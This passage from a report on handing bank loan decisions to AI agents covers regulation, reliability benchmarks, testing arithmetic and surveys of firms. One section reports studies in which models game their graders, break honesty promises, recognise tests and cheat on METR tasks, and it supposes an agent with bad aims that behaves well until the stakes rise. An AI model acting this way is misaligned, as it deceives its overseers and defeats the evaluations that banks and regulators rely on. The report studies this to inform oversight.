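Other law still requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons, whatever software made the decision. The agencies can also act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor control of model risk, as they can for other risks. But under its revised enforcement policy, the OCC (2026) will generally let a bank fix a problem before taking formal action, although it can act at any time if circumstances warrant. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank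 Enforcement* adds that practices leading to enforcement against a large bank may not do so at a community bank.

These powers also mainly concern the bank's own finances. The Financial Services Forum (2026), which represents the largest US banks, quotes an October 2025 proposal in which regulators wrote that their resources are best used on practices likely to do material harm to a bank's financial condition. An agent that wrongly refuses a few hundred people probably would not meet that description, unlike one that loses money on a large scale, so those people would have to rely on consumer law.

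In April the agencies promised to publish a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. Regulators often take this step before they write a rule. It is unclear whether the request has appeared. In September Hsu and colleagues still described a lack of supervisory expectations for agents.

If US banks keep their agents at low autonomy levels, the model risk guidance is not the direct cause, though it could have an indirect effect. Managers who spent 15 years under the 2011 procedure may apply it to agents out of habit or because they expect examiners to ask about it. Unclear rules can also slow adoption more than strict ones. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, complained that supervisors' inconsistent interpretations of the old guidance were a barrier to using AI. The complaint is self-interested, but a manager who cannot predict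 an examiner's view has a reason to wait.

### The OCC's guide for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026 with a supervisory framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following Executive Order 14434, the agency now uses "Super Intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, which this report calls AI. The framework is most relevant to generative AI and agents, since the April guidance covers the rest.

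It has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Many, such as privacy, cybersecurity, suppliers and internal audit, come from ordinary bank risk management. Others relate more to agents. Before using a loan agent, for instance, a bank might write down what the agent may do, which systems it can reach, who can call on it and when a person should review or suspend it. For a more autonomous agent, the bank might also rehearse how to detect and contain a failure and how to keep lending in the meantime.

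The framework's most useful idea is that a bank may classify a use of AI by the consequences of failure, how much agency it transfers to the system and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The April guidance instead set its scope by technique and excluded simple rules, however much harm they could do.

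"Transfer of agency" is close to what this report means by handover. Some of the detailed criteria concern an AI system's power more than its accuracy. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, lists reversibility, autonomy and the scope of permissions among the factors a bank may consider. An agent that can change access rights would rank high on these factors even if it never touched a customer's account.

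The wording is much weaker than in 2011, when a bank *should* reject a model that its developers could not fix. Now a bank's controls "could" become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure grow, and riskier uses "may" warrant less autonomy, more human oversight or more independent validation. A bank could let an agent refuse loans with only light checks without contradicting this wording.

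The framework also creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework is a resource for examiners, who should adjust their work to the materiality of each use. But Morrison Foerster tells clients that it offers insight into what examiners may consider. Banks that follow such advice will prepare for examiners' questions, so the framework may still lead them to raise their own standards.

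The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. An AI loan agent that makes bad loans creates credit risk, and one that breaks consumer law creates compliance risk. This keeps responsibility with people who already know the subject, but very different risks can end up under the same label. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of the early 2000s, when regulators and investors treated all debt with the top credit rating as about equally safe, whether a solid company had issued it or a bank had assembled it from risky mortgages. Similarly, a report could list both an agent that drafts memos and one that releases payments under "operational risk". The OCC's sorting by consequence reduces this problem, but only at banks that choose to use something like it.

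### How Britain, the European Union and Singapore differ

British banks face a procedure much like the American one of 2011. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises them, published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in 2023. They took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital using their own models. The principles cover inventory, tiering, independent validation and monitoring, and require the bank to make a senior manager accountable for all of this work. They set no general error rate either. Their definition of a model allows for qualitative outputs, so a system that writes an assessment of a loan applicant can count as a model in Britain, whereas the American definitions require a number.

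The EU has gone furthest in making requirements legally binding. Its AI Act of 2024 classes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Developers of such systems must manage their risks, keep records, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and design them so that people can oversee them. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act applies to lending apps as well as banks. US model risk guidance covers only banks, and the Consumer Bankers Association has asked regulators to extend it to non-bank competitors.

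However, the Act's credit category is narrow. It would cover an agent that decides who gets a loan but not one that moves the money afterwards. Hsu and colleagues also point out that the Act requires human oversight without defining levels of autonomy, and that it doesn't measure how reliably an agent works after deployment.

The timing of the EU AI Act is another weakness. Its duties for credit scoring were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Whether they bind lenders today depends on whether that amendment became law before the original date. A firm that could deploy its system during a postponement would face no delay from the Act.

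Singapore has focused on what an agent does from moment to moment. In July 2026 its financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, and industry partners published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, a reference model for firms to build on. If a loan agent tries to release $20,000, for example, software first checks which agent is acting, on whose authority, whether the bank's controls permit the action and whether it exceeds a risk threshold. The software then decides what happens to the request and records it in a log that would show any tampering.

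Such checks suit agents better than an annual review does, because they apply to every action, including ones that no validator foresaw. They also let a bank extend an agent's authority gradually, for example by first allowing payments of only up to $1,000. But they test only whether an action is permitted, so an agent with authority to refuse loans can pass every check and still refuse a loan it should have approved.

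### Why validation fits agents badly

The credit model from the start of this section stays the same between reviews. Given the same applicant, it returns the same estimate, and it changes only when the bank changes it. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, argue that agents lack this stability. (This is Advaith Narayanan, not the Arvind Narayanan of *AI as Normal Technology*.)

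An agent may handle the same loan file differently on two occasions. It might check the payslip before the credit record one day and skip the payslip the next. It also chooses its tools as it works, so nobody can fully list its inputs in advance. If it passes part of the work to another agent, its result depends on a system that its validators may never have examined. The supplier of the underlying language model can also update it without the bank changing anything. The bank's inventory would then still list the agent as valid, even though the validators tested an earlier version.

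A single round of tests can establish little about an agent's reliability. For the riskiest agents, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose recording at least 500 runs before use. If all 500 finish without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than about 0.6% of the time. At 10,000 applications a month, that could still mean up to 60 failures. The estimate also assumes that the test cases resemble real applications and that the agent doesn't change.

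Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, make a similar argument about trading. They imagine a hedge fund whose trading model retrains every month and relies on a language model from a supplier. An upgrade by the supplier could change the fund's returns without setting off any alarm, because the data feed, the language model and the trading software would each be working properly. Limits on what the system may trade would not reveal the change either, since the system could change its strategy and stay within them.

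These criticisms are partly unfair to the 2011 guidance, under which banks were already expected to keep monitoring models, validate them again after material changes and consider how models depend on one another. Validators could in principle do all this for an agent, but they would have to do it far more often. A yearly review is manageable for a scorecard that changes every two years, but an agent's tools, instructions and underlying model may all change within a month. Narayanan and Nagaraj also note that traditional practice includes no set procedure for handling other systems when one fails validation.

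The proposed method would let an agent run only while the inventory listed it as valid. A failed test or a supplier's update would change that status at once, and any agent that depended on a failed one would stop too. In its designers' simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. This confirms that the method works as designed, but the agents were invented, so it is no evidence that a real bank would catch its failures. The method would also let software decide when to stop a bank's agents. This is comparatively safe to automate because a person can restart an agent stopped by mistake, although customers may suffer if the agent was doing something urgent.

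### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues keep the idea of evidence before use but change what the evidence is about. Their Agent Reliability Profile makes a claim about one deployment of an agent in one bank. The claim is that the agent works reliably at a stated autonomy level, in a stated setting, for stated actions and under stated controls. They write its scope as

*S* = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*),

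where *T* is the autonomy level, *O* the setting, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ the actions that the agent may and may not take, and *C* the controls around it.

For the loan agent, *T* might be T2, with a person approving every material step. The setting *O* might be personal loans of up to $20,000 to existing customers in one state. *A*⁺ could include reading files, analyzing them and writing internal notes, while *A*⁻ would include contacting applicants and moving funds. *C* might be restricted credentials, a full log and a tested way to switch the agent off. The Profile does not cover business loans or new customers, so the bank would need new evidence to use the agent for them.

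Each part of the claim can be false. The agent may keep working on a business loan application that it should have passed to a person. Its credentials may let it change records that the bank's policy allows it only to read. A control may exist in a document but not in the running system. Traditional validation reports can contain the same information, but each bank presents it differently, which makes the reports hard for an examiner to compare.

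The Profile also sets minimum results, called floors, and missing a single safety floor blocks an agent, however well it does on average. In one worked example, an agent reviews bank alerts about possible money laundering and drafts an explanation for an analyst. It must not invent any facts, so an agent that made up a transaction in 1% of its drafts would fail even if the other 99% were excellent.

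There are three levels of assurance. At Level 1 the bank compiles the Profile from its own documents and software settings, and tests nothing. At Level 2 it runs tests on the agent in its own environment. At Level 3 a qualified outside assessor runs those tests. A bank can reach different levels for different parts of the claim, but the overall level is the lowest of them:

*L* = min(*L*_T, *L*_O, *L*_A, *L*_C).

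If an outsider has tested the loan agent's autonomy, setting and actions, but the bank has only described its controls, the whole Profile stays at Level 1. A bank therefore can't use strong evidence about one part to distract from weak evidence about another. A separate mark shows whether the agent has also taken a standard test that allows comparison between banks.

The sample Profiles expire after a month or at the next material change, so they account for supplier updates. Hsu and colleagues describe a payments agent whose supplier releases a new model version. The bank suspends the agent's Profile until it has rerun the tests, and the responsible committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day. If the bank also bars agents from running without a valid Profile, the agent cannot run until its Profile is valid again.

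Frequent expiry of Profiles would create a lot of work. The bank BNY has more than 125 live uses of AI on its internal platform. If each needed a new Profile every month, BNY would have to produce more than 1,500 a year. Software could generate most Level 1 Profiles automatically, but testing costs more, and Level 3 also requires outside assessors. BNY also has 20,000 employees building agents on the platform, so testing every agent separately is hardly realistic.

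Hsu and colleagues would therefore give such a platform a Profile, which sets a limit on what any agent built there can do. If one agent exceeded that limit, it would disprove the Profile's claim and void the Profiles of all the other agents that relied on it. This approach would greatly reduce testing as long as the limit held, but a single fault in the platform could affect thousands of agents. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a settled method for testing a platform on that scale.

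It is hard to predict whether Profiles would slow handover. A bank that now lets an agent run for a year after one review would have to stop and test it more often, but banks that now refuse to use agents because they can't judge them might start, as Hsu and colleagues hope. They also warn that if an agent at a regulated bank causes serious harm before a common standard exists, regulators may respond with crude restrictions. That could delay handover much more than any current rule does.

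The Profile is still a working draft, and no regulator requires it. Hsu and colleagues have not yet decided who would qualify as an outside assessor or how many times a test should be repeated. The number matters because meeting a floor such as "no prohibited action during the test" is weak evidence after ten runs and much stronger evidence after 3,000.

The Profile doesn't assess fairness, which other rules cover, and it leaves the choice of controls to the bank and its regulators. It also sets no minimum accuracy for loan decisions. An agent that wrongly refused one creditworthy applicant in 50 could still earn a Level 3 Profile if the bank had set that error rate as its limit and no regulator required a lower one.

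## What tests of AI agents show about reliability

The Agent Reliability Profile lets a bank decide how often its loan agent may be wrong. Whether that limit delays the handover of loan decisions to AI depends on how reliable agents are and how much testing it takes to prove their reliability. Rabanser and colleagues measured agents' reliability in detail in work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

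### Fifteen models, five attempts at each task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA consists of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Tau-bench, which is closer to bank work, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows company policy and changes bookings or pays refunds. The agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should. Almost half of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors, so they used only the 26 that other researchers had verified.

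Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, adding typos and abbreviations typical of real customers. They also injected faults such as timeouts into about a fifth of the agent's tool calls, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a separate language model checked the logs for broken rules. These tests produced twelve measures in four groups.

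| Group | What the measures cover | Change over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Little. Agents choose similar actions each time but vary the order. |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope well with faults and formats. Rewording still hurts some of them a lot. |
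| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for tasks the agent gets right, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matches the success rate much better. It separates right from wrong somewhat better on tau-bench, but no better on GAIA. |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results when it does | Newer models break far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. |

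Rabanser and colleagues average the first three groups into an overall score. They keep safety separate because an average could hide disastrous behavior that occurs only 1% of the time. The overall score rose only slightly in two years, while accuracy climbed steadily. Gains were moderate on Tau-bench and minimal on GAIA, perhaps because Tau-bench's service-desk tasks offer fewer ways to go wrong than GAIA's tasks on the open internet. If so, agents may become reliable at processing standard loan applications well before they are reliable at open-ended research.

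The weak results on predictability matter most for a bank that wants to move from T2 to T3. A T3 agent passes an application to an officer only when it is uncertain, so its confidence has to be lower on the applications it gets wrong. If an agent is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, its confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't show which applications to check. On tau-bench, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence barely improved most models' accuracy on the rest. Only two Claude Opus models did modestly better. A sensible bank would hesitate to rely on such handoffs even if no rule required it to be cautious.

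### How the consistency score works

If an agent succeeds in a share *p̂* of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency for that task is

(2*p̂* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1. One that succeeds in four has *p̂* = 0.8 and scores 0.6² = 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The score falls this steeply because it measures how far the agent's success rate is from 50%. An agent that fails all five runs therefore also scores 1.

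Scoring an agent as reliable even when it fails consistently is useful to a bank. Suppose two loan agents each handle 60% of files correctly. One always succeeds with salaried applicants and always fails with self-employed ones, so it scores 1, and the bank can send the self-employed to a loan officer. The other gets every file right in three runs out of five, so it scores 0.04, and the bank would have to check everything. With only five runs, the score is slightly too high, since an agent that tossed a coin would average 0.2 instead of 0.

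The study is limited because it used only two sets of tasks, ran each in only one software setup, and relied on a language model to judge rule violations. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and a finding of slow progress supports its argument. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan respond in their blog post *New Paper* that they chose the measures before running the experiments.

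They also give reasons why they could be wrong. Unpredictable errors would matter less if agents made very few of them, though they think unsupervised, high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They reject a straight-line projection of their results, which would reach perfect reliability in three years, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. If each cut also takes as long as the one before, error rates fall as they did in the earlier model of the bank. If the error rate halved every six months, accuracy would take about 40 months to rise from 90% to 99.9%.

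### Results since then

Later tests still find that agents often give different results on the same task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions. Results varied on 18% of them for one of OpenAI's GPT Sol models and on 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet. This barely showed in the average scores, because tasks that went better on the repeat offset those that went worse. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran many combinations of model and software on four tasks. Counting each combination on a given task as one case, the agent finished in some runs but not in others in 42% of cases.

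A bank that cares about such variation could count only the tasks an agent completes on every run, which is how *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability. This is much stricter than using an average success rate. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would complete a task five times in a row only 59% of the time.

The best-known measure of progress uses a much lower success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that an agent can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this "time horizon" for success rates of 50% and 80%, mostly on software tasks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, took from METR's report.

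METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two figures would put it at about half a minute. This is only an illustration, because the curve assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found almost no difference in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates. If they double every four months, half a minute becomes about half an hour in two years, so a low starting point is weak evidence that the delay will be long.

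Measurements of newer models are less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The pace of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time, but plausible errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could more than double or halve the horizons.

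In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Developers can train models most easily on problems whose answers software can check immediately, such as code. A bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was good, so agents' judgment about lending could improve more slowly than their programming.

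### What it takes to prove a low failure rate

No test can show that an agent never fails, but a long run without failures can rule out a high failure rate. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the bank needs enough trials to make that chance 5% or less:

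(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small.

In the earlier example, a bank that saved $20 per decision and bore the full $50,000 cost of an error would delegate once the error rate fell below 0.04%. To show that an AI meets that threshold, the bank would need about 7,500 trials without an error. For the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the same calculation requires three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to fly that many hours.

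The 7,500 trials are enough only if the loan agent makes no errors. If it makes one, the bank needs about 11,900 trials, and if it makes two, about 15,700. Even an agent with an error rate of 0.02%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 7,500 trials without an error. For a 90% chance, its error rate would have to be almost 30 times lower than the limit. If errors halve every six months, getting from the limit to that rate takes about 29 months. Requiring proof can therefore cause a much longer delay than the limit itself. A larger test that tolerates a few errors would shorten the wait, but someone would have to check the extra decisions.

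The trials also have to be independent. A bank that runs 1,500 loan files five times each has 7,500 runs but learns less than it would from 7,500 different files, because an agent that fails on a file once will probably fail on it again. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between runs from differences between tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* attributed 78% of the variation in Sonnet's scores to differences between tasks. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is that share. With *k* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.78, the bank's 7,500 runs are equivalent to about 1,800 independent ones.

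By this standard, the published tests of agents are very small. An agent that passed all 26 tau-bench tasks five times each would have 130 runs without a failure. Even if those runs were independent, they would rule out only failure rates above 2.3%.

Aircraft makers can calculate such low failure rates instead of testing for them, but banks cannot yet do the same for agents. Rabanser and colleagues explain that such calculations require a clear definition of failure, a known range of demands and fixed operating conditions, all of which agents lack. For example, if a loan agent approves the right applicant but skips the identity check, it is not obvious whether the agent has failed. The applicants, the documents they send and the bank's other software also keep changing.

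### When an update restarts the count

Strictly, 7,500 error-free decisions are evidence only about the version that made them, and a new version may come out before testing is finished, as in the earlier example of a limit of one error in 10,000. A reviewer who checks 100 decisions a day needs 15 weeks to check 7,500, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Five reviewers would finish in three weeks, so for a limit of 0.04%, updates make handover more expensive but don't prevent it. For a limit of one failure in a million, the same five reviewers would need 24 years.

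Restarting from zero seems excessive after a small change, and Hsu and colleagues would require only partial retesting for some updates. But it is hard to know which changes are small. Rabanser and colleagues warn that even minor edits to an agent's instructions can alter its behavior, and they found that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. If the bank reran 300 files after each update, it would almost certainly catch a version that fails 2% of the time. But if the failure rate had risen from 0.04% to 0.2%, the bank would more often than not see no failures.

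The bank could also refuse updates and keep the version it has tested. Its evidence would remain useful as long as the applicants and the surrounding software stayed much the same. But the bank would miss improvements, and might keep using a less reliable agent because it lacked enough evidence about any other. A strict threshold can therefore slow the replacement of one AI system by another, long after the bank has handed over the decision.

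### Why passing is not evidence of good aims

Reliability differs from *alignment*, which here means whether an agent pursues the goals people intend. Rabanser and colleagues measured only reliability. They stress that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goals, and that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults.

If loan officers grade two agents during training, one might learn to find borrowers who will repay, while the other learns to write files that officers approve. As long as the officers can recognize a bad loan, both agents produce the same files and get the same grades. They behave differently only when a bad loan looks good on paper or when nobody is grading.

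*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that training can produce agents of the second kind. The study gave copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training opposite beliefs about what their grader rewarded, then compared how the copies behaved. Later versions generally sided with the grader against users or developers more than earlier ones did. A late version was also far more likely to break a promise of honesty when it believed the grader rewarded only finishing the task.

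These experiments show why good test results cannot rule out bad aims in a bank's agent. A model that acts to get a high grade will do well on any test in which the grader rewards the right behavior. The experiments do not show that a bank's agent has bad aims, because they used coding tasks and none of these versions had received safety training. Højmark and colleagues also give examples of models that recognized a test for grade-seeking and chose the answer they thought was expected. Cheating is a related problem. METR (2026) detected more of it from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had run on the same software setup.

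This undermines the sample-size calculation, which assumes that an agent behaves the same way in use as in trials. If the agent can tell the difference, 7,500 trials without a failure show only how it behaves when it recognizes a trial, and running more trials would not fix that.

Checking real decisions is a partial remedy. If the bank secretly picks a random sample of last month's loans for review, the agent cannot behave well only on the loans that will be checked. This works for errors that occur regularly and that a reviewer can recognize. But it is likely to miss an agent that would misbehave only when given a rare opportunity, such as the power to widen its own permissions, because ordinary loan files contain no such opportunity. A reliability threshold could therefore hold back an error-prone but harmless agent for years and admit a reliable one with dangerous aims.

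### When less proof is enough

Most useful work requires far less than three billion hours of evidence. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required reliability should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable on its own. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants as tools whose work they would check.

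The bank's own arithmetic supports this. If it bears all the damage and its employees never err, it gains from delegating when the error rate is below *g*/*L*, where *g* is the saving per decision and *L* the damage per error. Putting that rate into the 3/*p* rule gives

*n* ≈ 3*L*/*g*.

The number of clean trials needed is proportional to the damage an error can do. Hsu and colleagues list controls that reduce this damage, such as caps on transactions and the ability to roll back a change. If the bank can catch and reverse most errors, so that each costs $500 instead of $50,000, it needs 75 clean trials instead of 7,500.

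It can also release the agent in stages and collect evidence as it goes. With a saving of $20 per decision, the stages might look like this:

| Independent decisions without an error | Error rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Largest damage per error at which the bank still gains |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Above 4% | $500 |
| 300 | Above 1% | $2,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | $20,000 |
| 7,500 | Above 0.04% | $50,000 |

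This is a good answer to the objection that agents can never prove themselves, but it depends on the bank noticing errors, because the bank can reverse a wrongful refusal only if it learns that the refusal was wrong. Small errors can also add up despite a limit on each transaction. A fault that costs $500 per file costs $5 million across 10,000 files. An agent with bad aims might also behave well at every stage until the stakes were high enough.

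Staged release also makes the threshold less likely to cause delay. Each stage in the table requires several times as much proof as the one before, but the agent is already working while the bank collects it. If no errors turn up, a single reviewer could check all 7,500 decisions in 15 weeks, so a bank could move from trivial decisions to serious ones within a year, with good evidence for each step. Gradual loss of control could happen in the same way. The burden of proof stays heavy only for actions that the bank cannot cap or undo, such as letting an agent grant access to other agents, and only if the bank includes its own loss of control in *L*. A bank that counts only financial damage would leave that out.

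## What surveys show about the autonomy financial firms give AI

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, four in five of the British financial firms that answered detailed questions about AI agents were using them, but only about two firms let agents act broadly on their own. This was the Bank's fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. A bank that released an agent in stages could in principle give it much more autonomy than this within a year, so something other than a lack of interest is probably holding firms back.

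### Two firms out of 105

Taking part was voluntary, and firms had until July 31 to reply, as Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, told clients of a law firm. The regulators received 196 responses from banks, insurers, investment firms and others, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. A firm could report several kinds of use:

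| What the agents do | Share of firms | Rough equivalent on the T0 to T4 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | T0 or T1 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | T2, T3 or T4, depending on whether anyone approves the actions |
| Act alone except where certain actions need approval | 22% | T2 or T3 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | T4 |

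The 2% figure represents about two of the 105 firms. In a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, and this sample was not random. Firms that use agents had more reason to finish a long questionnaire about AI, so the 80% probably overstates how common agents are. The 2% may be too low, because a firm that gives its agents unusual freedom may be reluctant to tell its regulator.

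The 2% is also a poor measure of handover. If an agent refuses loan applicants under a predefined rule and no officer reviews the refusals, the bank has handed over that decision completely, yet the agent still belongs in the 46%. The share of firms that have handed over at least one narrow decision is therefore probably well above 2%.

In the survey, no more than 9% of firms used agents for the most serious actions (executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers) or planned to within a year. More firms let agents write to customers automatically, with 16% already doing so and 34% either doing so or planning to.

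Most of the growth in AI has been in less important work, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organizations try AI on low-stakes work first. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, down from 16% in 2024. The number of highly material systems still rose, so the total number of systems must have more than doubled. But the number of responding firms also rose, from 118 to 196, so the average firm may have no more highly material systems than before.

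### Why the 2024 figures are not comparable

In the Bank of England's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% (about 13% of all use cases) were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions alone, but people were supposed to oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous.

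A use case is a single application of AI, such as scoring loan applications, and one firm can have dozens. The 2024 figure is a share of use cases, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms. The difference is large. The median firm in 2024 had nine use cases. If each had an independent 2% chance of being fully autonomous, the chance that such a firm had at least one would be

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%.

If the 2% of use cases that were autonomous had been spread randomly across firms, a large British bank with the median of 39 use cases would have had about a 55% chance of having at least one. Autonomous systems probably cluster in certain firms, so the true share of such banks with one was likely lower, but the share of all firms with at least one could easily have been far more than 2%.

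This doesn't mean that autonomy has fallen since 2024, because the earlier survey covered AI of every kind and the 2026 question was about agents. The most common type of model in 2024 was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. It accounted for 32% of use cases, against 10% for transformers, the type of model behind chatbots. Some of the fully autonomous systems of 2024 may have been fraud models that block card payments, which few people would call agents. The respondents also changed between the two surveys, and the regulators warned against direct comparison.

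### Systems that firms do not know well

In 2026, outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems and 53% of highly material ones, the latter up from 35% in 2024. Wraight reports that only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

This weakens reliability thresholds, and the autonomy figures can't show it. A bank that relies on the developer's assurances has not validated the system, even if the bank's inventory lists the system as approved. In the survey, 54% of firms said they struggled to apply model risk management principles to suppliers' models, making this the most common governance problem reported.

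The same lack of knowledge can also slow adoption. Limited transparency was a major constraint on buying AI for 34% of respondents, and 40% said the same of information security and operational resilience. One bank may wait because it cannot inspect a supplier's loan agent, while another may buy the agent and rely on the contract. If an officer at the second bank approves each loan, a survey that covers only autonomy would count the bank as T2, even though the bank knows little about how the agent reached its answer.

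Firms expect to become more dependent on suppliers. Today 40% rate critical dependencies on suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expect to do so over the next one to three years. The three largest cloud providers already account for 79% of the cloud relationships that firms reported.

### A global survey with different answers

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of the 352 financial firms it surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026 had adopted agents to some degree. Of all the firms, 29% were running pilots and 23% had gone further. The 52% is far below the 80% that had deployed agents in Britain, but far above 2%. Both the 52% and the 80% measure how many firms use agents, not how many give AI autonomy.

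Neither figure measures how much authority firms give AI over final decisions. The Cambridge researchers define agentic AI as systems that pursue a goal through a series of autonomous steps, choosing tools and revising their approach as they go. An agent that reads a loan file, checks the applicant's income and drafts a decision fits this definition even if an officer must approve the result.

Timing and sample probably explain much of the gap between 52% and 80%. The Cambridge survey ended about six months before the British one. More than half of the firms in the Cambridge sample were based in emerging and developing economies, 58% were fintechs (younger firms that provide financial services mainly through technology), and 37% had fewer than 50 employees. The questions also differed. A British firm could count a single coding assistant as a deployed agent, whereas firms in the Cambridge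 survey placed themselves on a maturity scale, where a firm with one assistant might have chosen the pilot stage.

The two surveys are also likely to be biased in opposite directions. British firms were answering their regulators, which gave them a reason to sound careful. The Cambridge researchers warn that their respondents were often the people promoting AI inside the firm, who had reason to report success.

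The Cambridge data allow a crude comparison between established institutions and fintechs, many of which face lighter supervision than banks. Among fintechs, 33% are piloting agents, compared with 24% of established institutions, but the shares that have moved beyond pilots are almost equal, at 25% and 23%. If supervision were the main obstacle, the gap should widen after the pilot stage, because validators and compliance staff have more to object to in a finished system than in a trial. For AI of all kinds, however, the gap does widen, with 19% of fintechs putting themselves at the most advanced stage, compared with 6% of established institutions. The researchers attribute this to old computer systems, slow organizations and stricter security requirements, only the last of which resembles a threshold.

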